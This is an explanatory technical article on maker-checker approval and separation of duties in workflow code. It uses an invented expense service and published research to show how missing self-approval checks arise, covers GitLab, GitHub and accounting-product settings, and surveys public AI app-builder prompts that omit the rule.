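# Self-approval in AI-generated workflow code: the missing separation of duties

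## What maker-checker approval is and how code loses it

Maker-checker approval is a business control in which one person, the maker, enters a transaction and a different person, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. Banks use it for payments, and many companies use some version of it for expense claims, refunds, supplier invoices, software deployments and system access requests. The requirement that at least two people take part is also called the four-eyes principle. Maker-checker approval is a form of separation of duties (auditors often write "segregation of duties"), the practice of dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone.

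When a company moves an approval process into software, somebody has to write in the rule that people can't approve their own submissions. Without that rule, an approval feature can still look finished. It can list pending items, let only managers use the Approve button, and record who approved what and when, yet never check whether the approver is also the submitter. Designers of secure systems were making this mistake by 1990, and language models, which now write a good deal of this code, can make it too.

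### An expense service with one missing comparison

In a small, invented expense service, each claim is a row in a database. The field `submitted_by` holds the user who entered the claim, `payee` the person who will receive the money, and `amount` the sum. `status` starts as pending, and `approved_by` and `approved_at` stay empty until someone approves the claim. Ana is an employee. Ben is a manager who approves his team's claims and files his own for work travel.

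The approve endpoint is the piece of server code that runs when a user presses Approve. In Python it might look like this:

```python
@app.post("/expenses/{expense_id}/approve")
def approve(expense_id: int, user=Depends(current_user), db=Depends(get_db)):
    expense = db.get(Expense, expense_id)
    if expense is None:
        raise HTTPException(404, "No such expense")
    if "manager" not in user.roles:
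        raise HTTPException(403, "Only managers can approve expenses")
    if expense.status != "pending":
        raise HTTPException(409, "Expense is not pending")

    expense.status = "approved"
    expense.approved_by = user.id
    expense.approved_at = datetime.now(timezone.utc)
    db.commit()
    return {"status": expense.status}
```

Ben returns from a conference and files a claim for 900 dollars, payable to himself. He opens the list of pending claims, which includes his own and Ana's, and presses Approve on his own. The endpoint loads the row, checks that Ben has the "manager" role and that the claim is pending, and writes the approval.

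| Field | After Ben submits | After Ben approves |
|---|---|---|
| `submitted_by` | ben | ben |
| `payee` | ben | ben |
| `amount` | 900.00 | 900.00 |
| `status` | pending | approved |
| `approved_by` | (empty) | ben |
| `approved_at` | (empty) | date and time of the click |

The code correctly checks that Ben is a manager, and managers may approve expenses. But a role check tests only the user. `is_manager(user)` takes one argument, so it returns true for Ben whichever claim he is viewing. If that result is enough to let him approve Ana's claim, it is also enough to let him approve his own. A narrower role, such as "expense approver", has the same problem as long as the people who hold it also file expenses.

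A relational check takes two arguments, the user and the item, and tests how the one stands to the other. Here it would be `user.id != expense.submitted_by`. With that condition added, Ben's request on his own claim fails and his requests on Ana's claims go through as before. The service already stores everything the comparison needs. (The corrected code, and the other routes by which a claim can become approved, come later, with enforcement.)

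In words, the rule is that for every approved expense, the approver is a different person from the one who submitted it. As an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the program can reach, it reads:

```
for every expense e:
    e.status = approved  ⇒  e.approved_by ≠ null
                            and e.approved_by ≠ e.submitted_by
```

Without the null condition, a claim with no recorded approver would satisfy the formula trivially. If the service later gains a "paid" status, the left-hand side has to cover it too, or the formula will no longer apply once a claim is paid. The formula also compares account identifiers, whereas the rule is about people. If Ben has a second login for administrative work, he can submit a claim with one and approve it with the other.

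Ordinary use is unlikely to expose the gap. Ana submits, Ben approves, and the feature works whether or not the code checks that they are different people. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that mistakes opening an unwanted path of access go unnoticed in normal use, because people do not usually try improper paths. They advised designers to grant access by explicit permission rather than rely on explicit exclusion. A mistake in a permission usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in an exclusion lets somebody in and nobody complains. The ban on self-approval is an exclusion from a manager's general permission, which is the kind of rule they advised against relying on. Rewording it as a permission ("managers may approve claims that someone else submitted") helps a reader of the code, but a programmer who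 forgets the last four words still lets managers approve their own claims.

### What the second person is for

The control guards against mistakes and fraud. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) called fraud prevention by far the dominant security issue in commercial organizations. In an ordinary mistake, Ben types 900 where the receipt shows 90. A colleague looking at the receipt catches it, but Ben may well not, since he has already misread the receipt once.

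Purchasing is the usual example of how this fraud works. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that someone who can both create and approve purchase orders can easily approve a phony one and pocket the money. If two different people must act, the same fraud requires a conspiracy, which is more likely to be exposed. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (2015), a proposal for controlling access through the recorded relations between users and objects, gives a variant in which a user registers himself as a supplier and then approves his own invoices. In both cases the dishonest person has every permission the fraud requires, and the only fault is that one person can combine them.

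Approval takes a second person, rather than more checks by a program, for a reason David Clark and David Wilson gave in 1987, in the paper that brought accounting controls into computer security research. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, by Nash and Poland, summarizes the purpose as keeping a system's data matched to the real things they stand for, which the system cannot normally verify directly. A row that records a 900-dollar hotel bill is equally well formed whether or not Ben stayed at the hotel. The company therefore splits the operation into parts and has different people carry them out, on the theory that a false record then has to get past somebody with no stake in it.

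The theory fails when the second person does have a stake. If Ben and another manager agree to approve each other's invented claims, every row satisfies the invariant. Some measures make such collusion harder, but they don't eliminate it. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random the people who perform an operation, so that, as Simon and Zurko put it, a planned collusion would be safe only by chance. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It divided the authorizing officers into a Green team and a Yellow team. Managers activated one or two officers from each team every day, and each instruction needed one approval from each team. Several thousand were in use, and auditors accepted them. The invariant doesn't ensure diligence either, because it also holds when the checker presses Approve without opening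 the receipt.

### From two keys to a history on each record

"Separation of privilege" is one of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, and they credit it to an observation R. Needham made in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key because its owner can give the keys to different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The approve endpoint above also has two conditions, the manager role and the pending status, but it lacks this protection because Ben meets both by himself.

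In Clark and Wilson's 1987 model, the two main defences against fraud and error were separation of duty and the well-formed transaction, which lets users change important data only through approved procedures. The system had to keep a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data items that the procedure may touch on that user's behalf. A security administrator had to work out by hand which triples kept duties apart. Simon and Zurko remark that administrators rarely repeated this laborious job, so users' permissions stayed fixed.

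Several researchers later tried to implement the Clark-Wilson rules on existing security systems by simplifying the triples, replacing individual users with job functions. In 1990, Nash and Poland tested one such scheme, by Theodore Lee, against a purchasing department. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment, but an officer with spare time may also help enter invoices when there is a backlog. To permit that, the scheme has to allow the officer role to do both jobs. The system then cannot stop an officer from verifying an invoice she entered herself. Nash and Poland concluded that Lee's scheme checked the user's role when it needed to check the individual user, and they found the same defect in another published design. The approve endpoint in the case of Ben's 900 dollars has the same flaw.

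Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed a notation that avoids this flaw. It attaches to each object an expression that constrains the pattern of transactions on it and becomes a history as people carry them out. His 1990 paper gives the example of a check voucher, which a clerk prepares and a supervisor approves before a clerk issues the check. When Tom prepares a voucher, his name replaces "clerk" in the first line of the expression, and when Dick approves it, his name replaces "supervisor" in the second. The third line calls for a clerk. Tom is a clerk, but the system rejects his attempt to issue the check because the users in one expression must all be different. Another clerk, Harry, can issue it.

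An expense claim in the same style has two lines. On the left is a fresh claim, and on the right the same claim after Ben has filed it:

```
submit  • employee;            submit  • Ben;
approve • manager;             approve • manager;
```

Ben is both an employee and a manager here, but he may not complete the second line because his name is already on the first. The mechanism applies this rule to every expression automatically, so whoever writes an expression cannot forget it. Most application code does not apply the rule automatically. Sandhu complained in 1990 that database and operating systems offered so little support for separation of duties that each application had to build the facilities from scratch. His complaint applies to the expense service, where the comparison exists only if somebody writes it.

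He also explained why paper had been better at this. The signatures on a paper form show the next person who has already signed it, whereas a database record's history usually goes into a separate audit trail that the approval step never reads. He proposed keeping the relevant part of that history in the record itself. Nash and Poland proposed much the same thing in plainer form. Each object gets a label with one slot per type of transaction. When a transaction succeeds, the system writes the user's ID into that slot, and it refuses any user whose ID already appears in another slot. The fields `submitted_by` and `approved_by` are two such slots, but the expense service doesn't refuse an approver whose ID is already in `submitted_by`.

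### Static and dynamic separation, with Ana and Ben

A company can separate makers from checkers when it assigns roles, which is static separation of duty, or at each transaction, which is dynamic. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009), a 1992 paper later put online, explains the difference with payments. Under a static policy, no one may hold both the role that initiates payments and the role that authorizes them. Under a dynamic policy, one person may hold both roles but may not authorize a payment they initiated. A system can enforce the static policy by checking roles alone, but for the dynamic policy it must also check the user ID.

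An administrator can verify static separation by reading the list of role assignments, without examining any transactions. It also suits duties that never overlap in practice. In the purchasing department that Nash and Poland describe, a data entry clerk is never permitted to authorize payments, so a fixed rule blocks no legitimate work.

The static rule doesn't work for expenses, though. If nobody may hold both the submitter and approver roles, Ana stays a submitter and Ben has to choose. He can keep approving his team's claims and never recover the cost of a hotel, or he can file claims and stop approving. Every other manager who travels faces the same choice. The company could appoint approvers who never spend anything, but that would take the decision away from the people who know whether the trip was necessary. More likely, Ben asks Ana to enter his claim for him. The row then has Ana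 as `submitted_by` and Ben as `payee`, and Ben can approve his own reimbursement without breaking the static rule.

Researchers had reached the same conclusion about static separation by the 1990s. Simon and Zurko call it neither practical nor realistic, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. Nash and Poland observe that a customer would find a supervisor exceedingly unhelpful if he refused to answer an inquiry because the rules barred supervisors from clerical tasks. In Sandhu's model, a supervisor should be able to act as a clerk when the clerks are at lunch, but must then be unable to approve the voucher he has just prepared. Sandhu warns that without dynamic separation, such hierarchical roles "would be extremely dangerous". Ben is in the position Sandhu describes, because a manager in the expense service can do everything an employee can do and can also approve.

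"Dynamic separation of duty" covers several different rules, so choosing it from a product's feature list doesn't determine which rule applies. Simon and Zurko collected the variants in use, which handle Ben's claim quite differently.

| Form of separation | What the rule forbids | Ben and his 900-dollar claim |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Membership of both roles | Ben must give up filing or approving |
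| Simple dynamic | Use of both roles at the same time | Ben files as an employee, switches role, and approves |
| Operational | Shared members, where the roles together cover every step of the task | Same as static, if submitting and approving are the whole task |
| Object-based | Acting on an item one has already acted on | Ben cannot approve it, and cannot correct a typing error in it either |
| History-based | Performing every step of the task on the same item | Ben cannot approve it if the task has two steps, but can if a clerk's payment counts as a third |

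The simple dynamic form can mislead because it is sometimes called just "dynamic separation of duty". It limits which roles a user may have active together. This helps somewhat against accidents, but Ben can still file a claim on Monday in one role and approve it on Tuesday in the other. The object-based form, which Nash and Poland introduced, stops him by permitting a transaction only if the user has authority for that type of transaction on that item and has carried out no other transaction on it. The approve endpoint checks the user's authority but not whether they have already acted on the item. The full rule is somewhat too strict for an expense service, where people often correct and withdraw their own claims. The history-based form, read literally, is too lenient once there is a third step.

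The expense service needs a rule about one pair of actions, submitting and approving. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* comes closest to stating it. The policy lists conflicting actions, and the system grants a user's request to perform one of them on an object only if the ordinary rules allow it and the system has never authorized that user to perform a different action from the list on the same object. If the list includes submitting and approving but not editing, Ben can fix his typing errors and approve Ana's claims, but another manager has to approve his own.

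Difficulty is a poor reason to omit this check. According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so hard to achieve that it should be optional in any official criteria. Sandhu disagreed, and Nash and Poland reported that their labels worked in practice with low overhead. A service that already stores both user IDs on the row needs only one comparison.

A better objection is that the rule holds up work when Ben is the only manager in the building. Nash and Poland warned that if rules stop work whenever the right colleague is at lunch, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords, and the record will then show two people where there was one. Their solution, which Sandhu also adopted, was to let a second authorized person take over responsibility for the earlier step, like crossing out a signature on a document and signing again. The first person is then free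 to approve. This is reasonable for a supplier's invoice, because the new signatory has no more interest in the payment than the old one. But if Ana re-signs the submission for Ben's hotel bill, `submitted_by` changes from Ben to Ana, the check passes, and Ben can approve a payment of 900 dollars to himself. The right field to compare therefore depends on the workflow, and a team has to choose it before anyone writes the check.

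## Deciding who must not approve

A check against `submitted_by` alone lets Ben approve his own hotel bill if Ana enters it for him. Checking the approver against `payee` as well prevents this. Refunds, deployments and access requests need checks on other fields, because each can involve someone other than the submitter who must not approve it.

Because the second person is there to catch mistakes and prevent fraud, a cautious rule excludes both the people who supplied an item's content and the people who gain from it:

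```
for every approved item x with approvals 1 to k:
    k ≥ required(x) ≥ 1
    person(approver_i) ∉ Excluded(x)           for each i
    person(approver_i) ≠ person(approver_j)    whenever i ≠ j
    approval_i applies to the current version of x
```

`Excluded(x)` is the set of people who may not approve x, and `person` maps a login to the person who uses it. The rule is the same as the familiar "approver differs from submitter" if x needs one approval, everyone has one login, nobody edits x afterwards, and `Excluded(x)` contains only the submitter.

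### Expenses and refunds

For an expense claim, the excluded set contains the submitter and the payee, who are usually the same person. When an assistant, Ana, files a claim for her manager, Ben, they are different people, and neither should approve it. Ben receives the money. Ana entered the amount, and because she works for Ben, she is also poorly placed to judge his spending.

Sage Intacct, an accounting package, treats this case differently. Its *Approve expense reports* help page says that supervisors approve their employees' expenses, but when a colleague enters an expense for an employee, the software designates that employee to approve it. Ben's confirmation is useful because he knows best whether Ana entered his hotel bill correctly, and he would notice a claim invented in his name. But treating it as an approval lets him authorize a payment to himself. The page doesn't specify whether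 a supervisor must then approve the expense too. A team that copies this design should treat Ben's confirmation as part of the submission and have someone else approve the expense.

Intacct also approves an expense report automatically on submission if the employee has no supervisor. This probably covers the head of the company, but it would also cover a new employee whose record doesn't list a supervisor yet. No second person takes part, so the report fails the first line of the rule. It would be safer to hold the report until someone names an approver. Intacct is stricter about administrators, who may approve only their own employees' reports.

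In a refund, an employee enters an amount and the account that will receive it. The excluded set contains that employee and the owner of the receiving account. Most customers are outsiders who can't log in to approve anything, but some are staff. If the set left out the owner, Ben could persuade Ana to enter a refund to his card and then approve it himself.

This is harder to check than an expense because the refund record holds a card or bank account number, while the approver has a user ID. The service needs to link the two. Payroll records can supply employees' bank account numbers, though probably not their card numbers. The company can also restrict refunds to the card that paid for the original purchase, so that only purchases by staff remain a concern.

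Comparing IDs will not catch a refund to Ben's wife's card. Wang and Li, in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, point out that collusion is much more likely between close relatives. Their access-control model therefore lets a company define its own relations between users, such as "close relative" or "same department", and require that two steps be done by people without a conflict of interest. The company then has to keep its list of relatives up to date, which may be worth the trouble for large refunds and supplier payments but probably isn't for hotel bills.

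### Deployments

A deployment installs a new version of a program on live systems, and several people may have contributed to it. Programmers save their changes as commits, push them to a shared server and propose adding them to the main version of the code in a merge request, which GitHub calls a pull request. After the merge, someone triggers the run that deploys the merged code.

The code-hosting services GitLab and GitHub have separate settings for these people. The defaults below come from GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* and GitHub's *About protected branches* and *Deployments and environments*.

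| Stage | Rule | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab merge request | The creator may not approve | On, but the creator can override it in a single merge request |
| GitLab merge request | People who added commits may not approve | Off |
| GitLab merge request | New changes remove earlier approvals | On |
| GitHub pull request | Someone other than the last person to push must approve the latest push | Off |
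| GitHub pull request | New changes dismiss earlier approvals | Off |
| GitHub deployment | Whoever started the run may not approve it | Off |
| GitHub pull request and deployment | The rules bind administrators too | Off |

The person restrained by the first default can bypass it by editing the approval rule on the merge request, so a project that relies on this default also has to turn on the setting that prevents such overrides. GitLab lets an organization turn these restrictions on for a whole group of projects, which stops a single project's maintainers from turning them off.

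Under the second default, Ana can open a merge request with one small commit, and Ben can add two hundred lines and then approve it. Excluding committers mostly prevents this. But if someone else rebases the merge request, replaying its commits on top of a newer version of the main code, Git records that person as the committer. GitLab warns that the earlier committer may then be able to approve. Git stores each commit's author separately, and a rebase normally keeps it. A GitLab feature request, *Add option to prevent merge request approval by users*, proposes excluding anyone who authored a commit, but the current settings page lists no such option.

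GitHub's last-push rule covers changes made after review, but it bars only the last person to push from approving. If Ben writes most of a pull request that Ana opened, and Ana then pushes a one-line fix, Ben's approval satisfies the rule because Ana pushed last. GitHub describes the option as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and says that dismissing old approvals is safer for teams worried about someone slipping unreviewed code into an approved request.

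GitHub once had the same gap as the expense service at the deployment stage. A required reviewer could start a run and then approve it, until GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent this. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deployment environments* defines the corresponding field, `prevent_self_review`, by who created the job, regardless of who wrote the code. Ben can therefore write a change, ask Ana to start the run and approve the deployment himself. GitHub says the setting ensures that more than one person always reviews such deployments, but Ana may have started the run without reviewing the change. Administrators can also bypass the protection rules unless someone disables that.

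GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans offer required reviewers for deployments only in public repositories, so a small company with private code on one of those plans can't configure this approval step without paying for a higher plan.

A release that collects a month's work may include commits from the whole team, so excluding every author could leave no one to approve it. It is more practical to exclude authors from approving their own changes at merge, when each change is still small enough for one colleague to read, and to exclude the person who triggers the run from approving the deployment. This works only if someone else approved each change at merge, so anyone whose commits skipped that step should also be excluded from approving the release.

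Coding agents make it harder to say who the author of a change is. When Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, writes a pull request, the person who requested it decided what the code should do but wrote none of it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that this person's approval does not count toward the required number and that another reviewer must approve. This rule is right because without it, one employee could both request and approve a change.

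GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in which administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a pull request requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits dismiss Copilot's approval as they would a human reviewer's. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot gives it, a programmer's change can reach the main code without a second person approving it. The announcement doesn't mention pull requests that Copilot itself wrote. A team that wants the four-eyes principle can use Copilot's review as an additional check and still require a human approver.

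### Access requests

An access request has a requester and a beneficiary, the person who will receive the access. They are different people when a manager requests access for a new employee. If the software bars only the requester from approving, an administrator can ask a colleague to file a request for him and then approve it himself.

Beneficiaries are sometimes hard to identify. If the request gives permissions to a group, every member benefits. If it gives them to a service account, which is a login for a program, the beneficiaries are the people who hold its password or key. A request for the approver role can also benefit the person who approves it. Ben could approve that role for Ana on Monday and have her approve his fake expenses on Tuesday, and neither record would show anyone approving their own request. Someone who doesn't submit items to that approver should decide who gets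 the role.

Access rules often also name who *must* approve, typically the beneficiary's manager. Wang and Li's model can express these requirements too. In one of their examples, a graduate student's advisor has to approve the student's study plan before the department's graduate officer does. With access requests, such a requirement can conflict with the rule against self-approval. A manager who requests payroll access for a new employee is both the requester and the designated approver. Someone else then has to approve the request, such as the person responsible for the payroll system. A team should decide who in advance, because this will happen with almost every new employee.

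### Delegates, second accounts and late edits

Before going on leave, Ben delegates his approvals to Ana. If the system records Ben as the approver whenever Ana acts for him, she can approve a claim she filed herself. She could also approve Ben's own claim. She neither filed it nor gains from it, but Ben chose her and her authority comes from him. A delegated approval should therefore count only if neither the delegate nor the person who delegated is in the excluded set, so the system has to record both IDs.

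The remedy for Ben's second login is to link every account to an employee number or similar identifier and compare those, but somebody has to keep the assignments correct. A contractor who comes back as an employee may get a new number, and a company that buys another may end up with two staff directories. Shared logins shouldn't have approval rights, because several people use the same ID and no record can show which of them approved.

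GitLab can require approvers to re-enter their password or repeat single sign-on before each approval. This protects against someone who finds Ben's laptop unlocked, but not against Ben himself, who knows both of his passwords.

Edits after approval create another gap. Suppose Carla, another manager, approves Ben's claim for 90 dollars and Ben then changes it to 900. The submitter and the approver are still different people, but nobody has approved 900 dollars. By default, GitLab removes approvals when someone adds changes to a merge request. It checks whether the content has changed by comparing an identifier that Git computes from the changes, so a rebase that leaves them intact doesn't have to remove approvals. Similarly, an expense service should return a claim to pending when the amount, payee or receipt changes, but need not do so when someone corrects a spelling in the description.

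Accounting products differ in how they handle changes to expenses and approvers. Intacct's *Configure Expenses* describes an option that lets users with edit permission reclassify expenses the company has already paid, for example by changing the date. Oracle's *Supervisor Approval of Expense Reports* explains that when an employee gets a new supervisor in NetSuite, Oracle's business software, any reports still awaiting approval lose their existing approvals and start the process again.

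An approver who edits an item becomes one of its makers. If Carla changes the amount on Ana's claim and then approves it, nobody else has checked her figure. She should instead return the claim to Ana for correction. GitLab has a comparable rule for code owners, the people responsible for particular files. A code owner who commits to a merge request cannot approve it if it affects files they own.

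### Several approvals on one item

Companies often want two approvals for larger sums, and Intacct allows up to five levels. Its documentation suggests the employee's manager for the first level and the department manager for the second. If Carla runs the department, she is both approvers for anyone who reports to her directly. Unless the software checks that the approvers are different people, she can give both approvals herself.

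The usual definition of separation of duties is too weak for this purpose. In *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) write (1, t, S′) for the constraint that nobody performs more than t of the steps in a set S′. Suppose S′ contains submission, first approval and second approval. With t = 2, nobody can do all three, but Ben can submit a claim and give it the first approval himself. Setting t = 1 requires three different people. The company almost certainly wants t = 1, but the requirement "no single person may complete the process" literally means t = 2.

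The notation covers only people who perform steps in the workflow. If an assistant files a claim for the payee, the payee performs no step, so the software must separately remove him from that claim's authorized approvers.

Some workflows also require the *same* person at two steps. In Wang and Li's example of a university grant proposal, four different people must prepare the proposal, draw up the budget, check compliance with regulations and review the accounts. The account manager who reviewed the accounts must then submit the proposal to the sponsor, because they are responsible for it. A rule that every step needs a new person would forbid this.

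### How many approvers a team needs

A claim that needs one approval requires two people, counting the submitter, and a claim that needs approvals from two different people requires three. If Ana files a claim for Ben and it needs two approvals, it requires four people, because neither Ana nor Ben may approve it.

These minimums assume that everyone is at work. Suppose a team has m approvers, one of them submits an item, and each of the others is absent with probability 0.1, independently. With one approval required, the item finds no approver if all m − 1 colleagues are away, which has probability 0.1^(m−1). With two required, it also gets stuck when exactly one colleague is present:

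```
one approval:    0.1^(m−1)
two approvals:   0.1^(m−1) + (m−1) × 0.9 × 0.1^(m−2)
```

| Approvers in the team, including the submitter | Stuck if one approval is required | Stuck if two are required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.37% |

A team with three approvers will rarely notice the no-self-approval rule unless the workflow requires a second approval, in which case about one item in five has to wait. The real figures are probably worse, because people take the same public holidays and go to the same conferences. But most absences end within days, and a late reimbursement does little harm.

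Wang and Li study the worst case, in which up to t people are missing, without assigning probabilities. They distinguish three situations by how long the work takes. In a process of about fifteen minutes, people are missing from the start or not at all. In one that lasts a day, people may leave partway and not return. In one that takes several days, they may come and go. If all approvers have the same permissions and one of them submits the item, the team needs t + 2 approvers for one approval and t + 3 for two in all three situations. If permissions differ, the requirement can differ between situations and is much harder to work out.

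### Checking whether an item can get through

You can't tell from headcount alone whether an item can get through when people hold different permissions. Suppose a claim needs a manager's approval and then a finance approval, and the submitter and two approvers must be three different people. The staff are Ana, who can only submit; Ben, who can submit and give the manager's approval; and Carla, who can give either approval.

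Ana's claims can get through if Ben approves first and Carla second. If Carla sees the claim first and gives the manager's approval, nobody is left to give the finance approval. Ben's claims can never get through, because Carla would have to give both approvals.

Researchers call the general question the workflow satisfiability problem. Its input is a set of steps S, a set of users U, a relation A ⊆ S × U that lists who may perform which step, and a set of constraints such as "these two steps need different users". A plan is a function π: S → U that assigns a user to every step. The problem is to decide whether some plan assigns every step to an authorized user and satisfies every constraint.

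The small company's workflow can be completed, because Ana, Ben and Carla can take the three steps in that order. But this check doesn't reveal Ben's difficulty. To find it, someone has to repeat the check with each person who may submit as the submitter. Crampton and colleagues describe the same technique for workflows already in progress. Before accepting a user for a step, the system treats each step that has an assigned user as open only to that user, then checks again whether the workflow can be completed. It would not let Carla give the manager's approval on Ana's claim, since that would leave no one to give the finance approval.

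Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete in their model, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. It remains NP-hard even if the only constraints are pairs of steps that need different users. Their proof starts from graph coloring, the problem of coloring the points of a network so that connected points have different colors, with steps as the points and users as the colors.

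That result matters little for an approval feature, because the hard cases in the proof have many more steps than users. Wang and Li showed that if constraints only require different users, the running time grows at most in proportion to k^(k+1) × n, where k is the number of steps and n is the size of the whole input. For three steps, k^(k+1) is 81. A step that at least k users may perform can always be assigned, because the other steps occupy at most k − 1 of them. The algorithm only has to try combinations for steps with fewer than k authorized users, and there are at most k^k of those combinations.

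Crampton, Gutin and Yeo later found faster algorithms and extended the method to limits on how many steps one person can perform and to rules based on an organization's hierarchy. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) reports similar results for other broad classes of constraint. Rules based on relations the company defines itself, such as family ties, are harder, and Wang and Li showed that the method probably cannot handle them in general. But with three steps and fifty users there are only 125,000 plans, so a program can try them all.

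A team can run this check whenever it changes someone's role or an approver resigns. It would then learn, before Ben files a claim, that his claims cannot be approved.

### Escalation, outside approvers and overrides

If no eligible colleague exists, the item can go up the management chain, go to someone outside that chain, or take effect immediately and be reviewed later.

Escalation is usually the easiest option. NetSuite already uses it for amounts. In Oracle's *Approving an Expense Report*, a report that exceeds one approver's limit moves up through management until it reaches somebody with enough authority. A conflict of interest or a long absence can also trigger escalation. The software has to apply the excluded set again at each level, because Ben may have filed the claim on behalf of his own boss. A senior manager may also know nothing about the trip and approve without looking closely.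 At the top of the chain, nobody is left to escalate to, so Intacct's automatic approval for people without a supervisor becomes a problem.

The person at the top of a company needs an outside approver, such as a board member for the chief executive's expenses or an external accountant for a firm with two employees. This adds some delay and requires giving an outsider access to the system. For payments, it is still preferable to an override because a second person must approve before the money leaves.

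Intacct has a related role, the "Unrestricted" approver, who can override the normal process and approve any report an employee has submitted. Intacct recommends choosing someone who isn't part of any established approval process, and warns that otherwise this person's decisions will always override those of the other approvers in that process. The documentation contains no exception for the unrestricted approver's own reports, so a company that uses the role should have someone else approve them.

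An emergency override lets one person act alone. If a faulty release takes a shop offline at three in the morning and only one engineer is awake, waiting for a second approval may do more harm than the control prevents. By default, GitHub lets administrators bypass deployment rules, which serves this purpose but also allows the bypass when there is no emergency.

A better override is available only to a few named people and requires a reason. It immediately notifies someone outside the excluded set, who must confirm or reverse the action by a deadline. The person who used the override cannot do that review or edit the log. The item should get its own status, such as `overridden`, instead of `approved`, so that the no-self-approval rule still holds for every approved item and the company can count its exceptions with a single query. An auditor may not accept the later review in place of an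 approval.

Overrides suit actions that a team can undo. It can roll back a deployment, and emergency access can expire automatically after a few hours, although neither undoes what happened in the meantime. Money is harder to recover once it has left, and reimbursements are rarely urgent, so Ben's 900 dollars can wait a week.

The table gives a starting point for each workflow. In every row, nobody may approve the same item twice, and a delegate may approve only if neither the delegate nor the person who delegated is on the list.

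| Workflow | Who must not approve | What cancels an approval | If nobody eligible remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | Submitter, payee, anyone who changed the amount | New amount, payee or receipt | Escalate; at the top of the company, use an outside approver |
| Refund | Employee who keyed it, owner of the receiving account; for large sums, their close relatives | New amount or receiving account | Escalate, or ask a manager from another team |
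| Code change, at the merge | Everyone who wrote or pushed commits, anyone who asked an AI agent for the change | Any change to the code under review | Ask a reviewer from another team |
| Deployment run | Whoever triggered it, authors of commits that nobody else approved | A different version of the code | Wait; during an outage, use a logged override |
| Access request | Requester, beneficiary, anyone who controls the account that gets the access | Wider permissions, new beneficiary, later end date | Ask the system's owner or escalate; in an emergency, grant access that expires |

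## Why requests for approval features leave the rule out

Companies that sell AI app builders often publish prompts for customers to copy. Base44, whose tool turns a plain-English description into a working app with a database and logins, provides six in *Build your own expense & budget approval app*. One prompt requests a workflow that "routes expense requests to designated managers for review and approval". The other five deal with the basic features, the database, spending charts, page layout and email notifications. None of the six covers a request made by a designated manager, so an app would fit the prompts whether it sent that request to another manager or back to the same one.

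RapidDev's *How to Build a Expense Tracking with Lovable* (2026) goes into much more detail. RapidDev is a software agency, and Lovable is another AI app builder. The first prompt in the tutorial sets out the database permissions. Managers can read their team's claims and update the fields `status`, `approved_by` and `rejection_reason`, but nothing in the prompt limits which claims they can update. A later prompt builds the approval page, where pressing Approve writes the manager's ID into `approved_by`. Further down the same page, under "Common pitfalls", RapidDev warns against letting employees approve their own expenses, and explains that the approver must be a different person even if the submitter is a manager. RapidDev evidently knew the rule, but a reader who pastes the prompts into Lovable in order never passes it on. (The suggested fix also has a technical fault, which comes up later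 with enforcement.)

The tutorial lists four pitfalls. The prompts guard against two of them by having Lovable keep receipts in private storage and save each receipt's location instead of a temporary link. They leave out the ban on self-approval and the server-side limits on the type and size of uploaded files. The fact that honest users would never run into either gap doesn't explain the omissions, because those users wouldn't notice publicly readable receipts either, and the prompts still require private storage.

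### Ten public prompts

Web searches for prompts that build expense, refund, access-request and deployment approvals found ten pages from eight publishers, and none of their prompts states that the approver must be someone other than the submitter. This finding covers only the text that a user would give to the AI, so it excludes RapidDev's warning about pitfalls. Seven of the pages concern expenses, and the other three concern purchases, leave and refunds. The searches found no prompts for deployments. The closest result for access requests was Flowhouse's *Approval Inbox*, a template that starts from setup questions.

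RapidDev published two more of the ten: *How to Build Expense tracking with V0* (2026), for the app builder V0, and *Build an HR Management System in Lovable*, which includes leave requests. ServiceNow's *Example prompts* is from the documentation for Build Agent, an AI tool for making apps on ServiceNow's business software. Three other app builders cover expenses, imagine.bo in *40+ Real App Prompts That Work*, Bubble in *How to Build an Employee Expense Management System with AI* (2026) and ToolJet in a guide. The purchasing prompts are in *How to build a purchase approval workflow* from Helix, a hosting service for AI-built apps. Budibase's *Customer Refund Request* instructs an AI agent that processes refunds, while the others are for building an app.

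The last column below shows what would happen to an approver's own item if the software did exactly what the prompt describes.

| Prompt | Who approves | The approver's own item |
|---|---|---|
| Base44, expenses | Designated managers | Not covered |
| RapidDev, expenses in Lovable | Managers | Normally absent from the manager's own queue, but the manager has permission to update it |
| RapidDev, expenses in V0 | Managers | Appears in the manager's own queue if filed under the same department |
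| RapidDev, leave | The employee's manager or an HR administrator | An HR administrator can approve it |
| ServiceNow, expenses | Not specified | Not covered |
| imagine.bo, expenses | Managers, who see all expenses in their team | Depends on whether the manager counts as part of the team |
| ToolJet, expenses | Managers; finance handles reimbursement | Not covered |
| Bubble, expenses | A manager up to $500; a manager and finance above that | Not covered, though finance would see the larger claims |
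| *How to build a purchase approval workflow* | People chosen by amount and category | Goes to the requester if the routing rule picks them |
| Budibase, refunds | The agent, or a human for escalated cases | Not covered |

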